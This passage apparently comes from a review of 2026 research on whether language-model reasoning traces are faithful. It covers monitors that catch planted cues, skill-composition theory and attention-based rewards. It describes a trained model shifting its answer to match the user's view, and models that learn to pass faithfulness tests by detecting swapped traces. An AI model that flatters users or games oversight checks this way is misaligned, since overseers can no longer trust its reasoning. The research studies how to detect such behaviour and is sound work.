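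The training made the influence of planted cues much easier to detect. On one set of logic questions, a monitor that read gpt-oss-120b's traces caught 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer before the model was trained this way, and 87% afterward, with false alarms below 3%. In one transcript, the trained model argued for one answer, then wrote that it would adjust its response "to align with your perspective". Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points, perhaps because the training didn't reward right answers.

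The improvement carried over to unfamiliar cues of the same general kind, but much less to cues that argue against an answer. A combined score for catching real influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. For more varied counterfactual questions, training made the second model's predictions only about 2 points more accurate. Hase and Potts found no transfer between the cues and these varied questions, so a developer would probably need to train on examples of many kinds of influence.

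Even perfect predictions would not identify the algorithm, because the second model could predict just as well from a trace that described the wrong method for a sum.

### Which combinations of skills training must cover

A model that has memorised its training questions should fail when familiar skills appear in a new combination. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations training has to include. It distinguishes skills, such as reversing a string, from routing, which determines where each earlier result is used in later steps.

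Their condition is that training must provide a "local witness" for every place where parts of a new question meet, but the whole combination doesn't have to appear. As a simplified example, suppose questions chain together skills from a set of 24, each skill is applied to the result of the one before, and only neighbouring skills affect each other. There are 331,776 chains of four skills but only 576 pairs of neighbours. Each chain of three contains two pairs, so 288 well-chosen chains of three could cover them all.

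The theorem shows that the locally learned rules then fit together without contradiction, but not that training will find them. A separate theorem proves that the skills and routing are identifiable, up to relabelling, from the distribution of *traces*, under assumptions about how skills appear in them. Scored answers alone are not enough for that result.

Kong and colleagues ran experiments with 24 string operations. The models first learned from worked traces of three-step tasks, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final string. Accuracy on unseen four-step tasks was 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after reinforcement learning on single operations, and 42.6% after reinforcement learning on three-step tasks. In another test, the researchers removed eight operations from reinforcement learning. Adding them back as isolated exercises helped little on deeper tasks,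 because the models had to practise them in combination with other operations.

Models with similar training scores can perform differently on new problems. In another comparison, two models had the same reinforcement learning, but the worked traces for one left out four operations. Their final accuracies were 98% and 96% on three-step combinations from training, but 55% and 36% on new combinations.

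These results are good evidence that the better models did more than memorise whole tasks, although they still failed on many new combinations. The reinforcement learning stage rewards only final answers, but the earlier training on worked traces also teaches the intermediate steps. The main drawback is that a developer has to know which skills a task involves, which is easy for artificial string operations but hard for most real questions.

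### A reward for attention patterns

In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that takes a network's attention weights and other activations as input.

One argument is that a reward based on text can't distinguish some internal processes, because attention takes weighted averages and different weights can give the same average. If three earlier tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, putting all the attention on the middle token gives 1, and so does dividing it equally between the other two. The rest of the network receives the same number either way, so it produces the same text. In general, for T tokens with value matrix V, two different attention matrices can give the same result whenever rank([V, 1]) < T, where 1 is a column of ones.

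The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that every such difference is a difference in reasoning, since some may matter no more than renumbering neurons.

The reward model has about 46 million parameters. It learned to score attempts with right answers above attempts with wrong ones, and real attention patterns above scrambled ones. During reinforcement learning, its score is added to the usual reward for the final answer, so the total reward no longer depends only on that answer. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 2.88 percentage points on average. The average accuracy of single attempts improved less, for example from 45.46% to 45.70% for the larger of the two models with the standard training algorithm.

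The scores seem to contain information about reasoning quality. Among correct answers, they correlated moderately (0.36 to 0.40) with another language model's ratings of the process. But the training labels came from final answers, so the reward model mainly learned which internal patterns accompany correct answers. The labels didn't identify which algorithm produced each answer.

The form of the update also limits what a reward on activations can do. With fixed weights, the same question and text produce the same activations, apart from rounding, so two attempts with identical text get the same score. The update raises or lowers the probability of that text, but doesn't directly push the network towards a different way of producing it. Training the network to use one parity algorithm rather than another would require a method that adjusts the activations themselves and a reliable way to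 recognise each algorithm.

### Models that learn to pass the test

When a test becomes part of training, the model is rewarded for passing it and may learn to do so without acquiring the property the test was meant to measure. Suppose half of all attempts have a swapped trace and earn reward for following it. A model could normally answer from the question, follow the trace only when it detects a swap, and earn as much as a model that always uses its trace.

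Akter and colleagues found signs of this problem. When the edits followed fixed rules, 71.3% of GSM8K answers changed, compared with 85.1% when another model learned to choose the edits. They attribute the difference to the model's ability to exploit predictable edits. On kinds of edits that never occurred in training, 64–76% of answers changed, so much of the sensitivity generalised. Tests that developers keep out of training are better evidence than the scores they train on. The same caution applies to Yu and colleagues' auxiliary rewards for causal importance and sufficiency.

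*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that a reward model that reads only text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a later rationalisation, and that rewarding traces that score well encourages fluent, confident ones. It also argues that all existing measures of faithfulness are behavioural proxies.

Developers could make swaps harder to notice by using traces the model wrote in other attempts at the same question, because a pasted trace would then be indistinguishable from a fresh one. But some of those traces contain mistakes, and in those cases the outcome reward favours correcting the mistake while the reward for using the trace favours repeating it.

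Answering from the trace alone largely avoids this conflict. The second model never sees the question, so it can't answer from the question instead of the trace, and recognising a test wouldn't help it. To keep that guarantee, developers would also have to hide the question from the second model in deployment, which would reduce accuracy. The loss was small on arithmetic but 13 points on MMLU.
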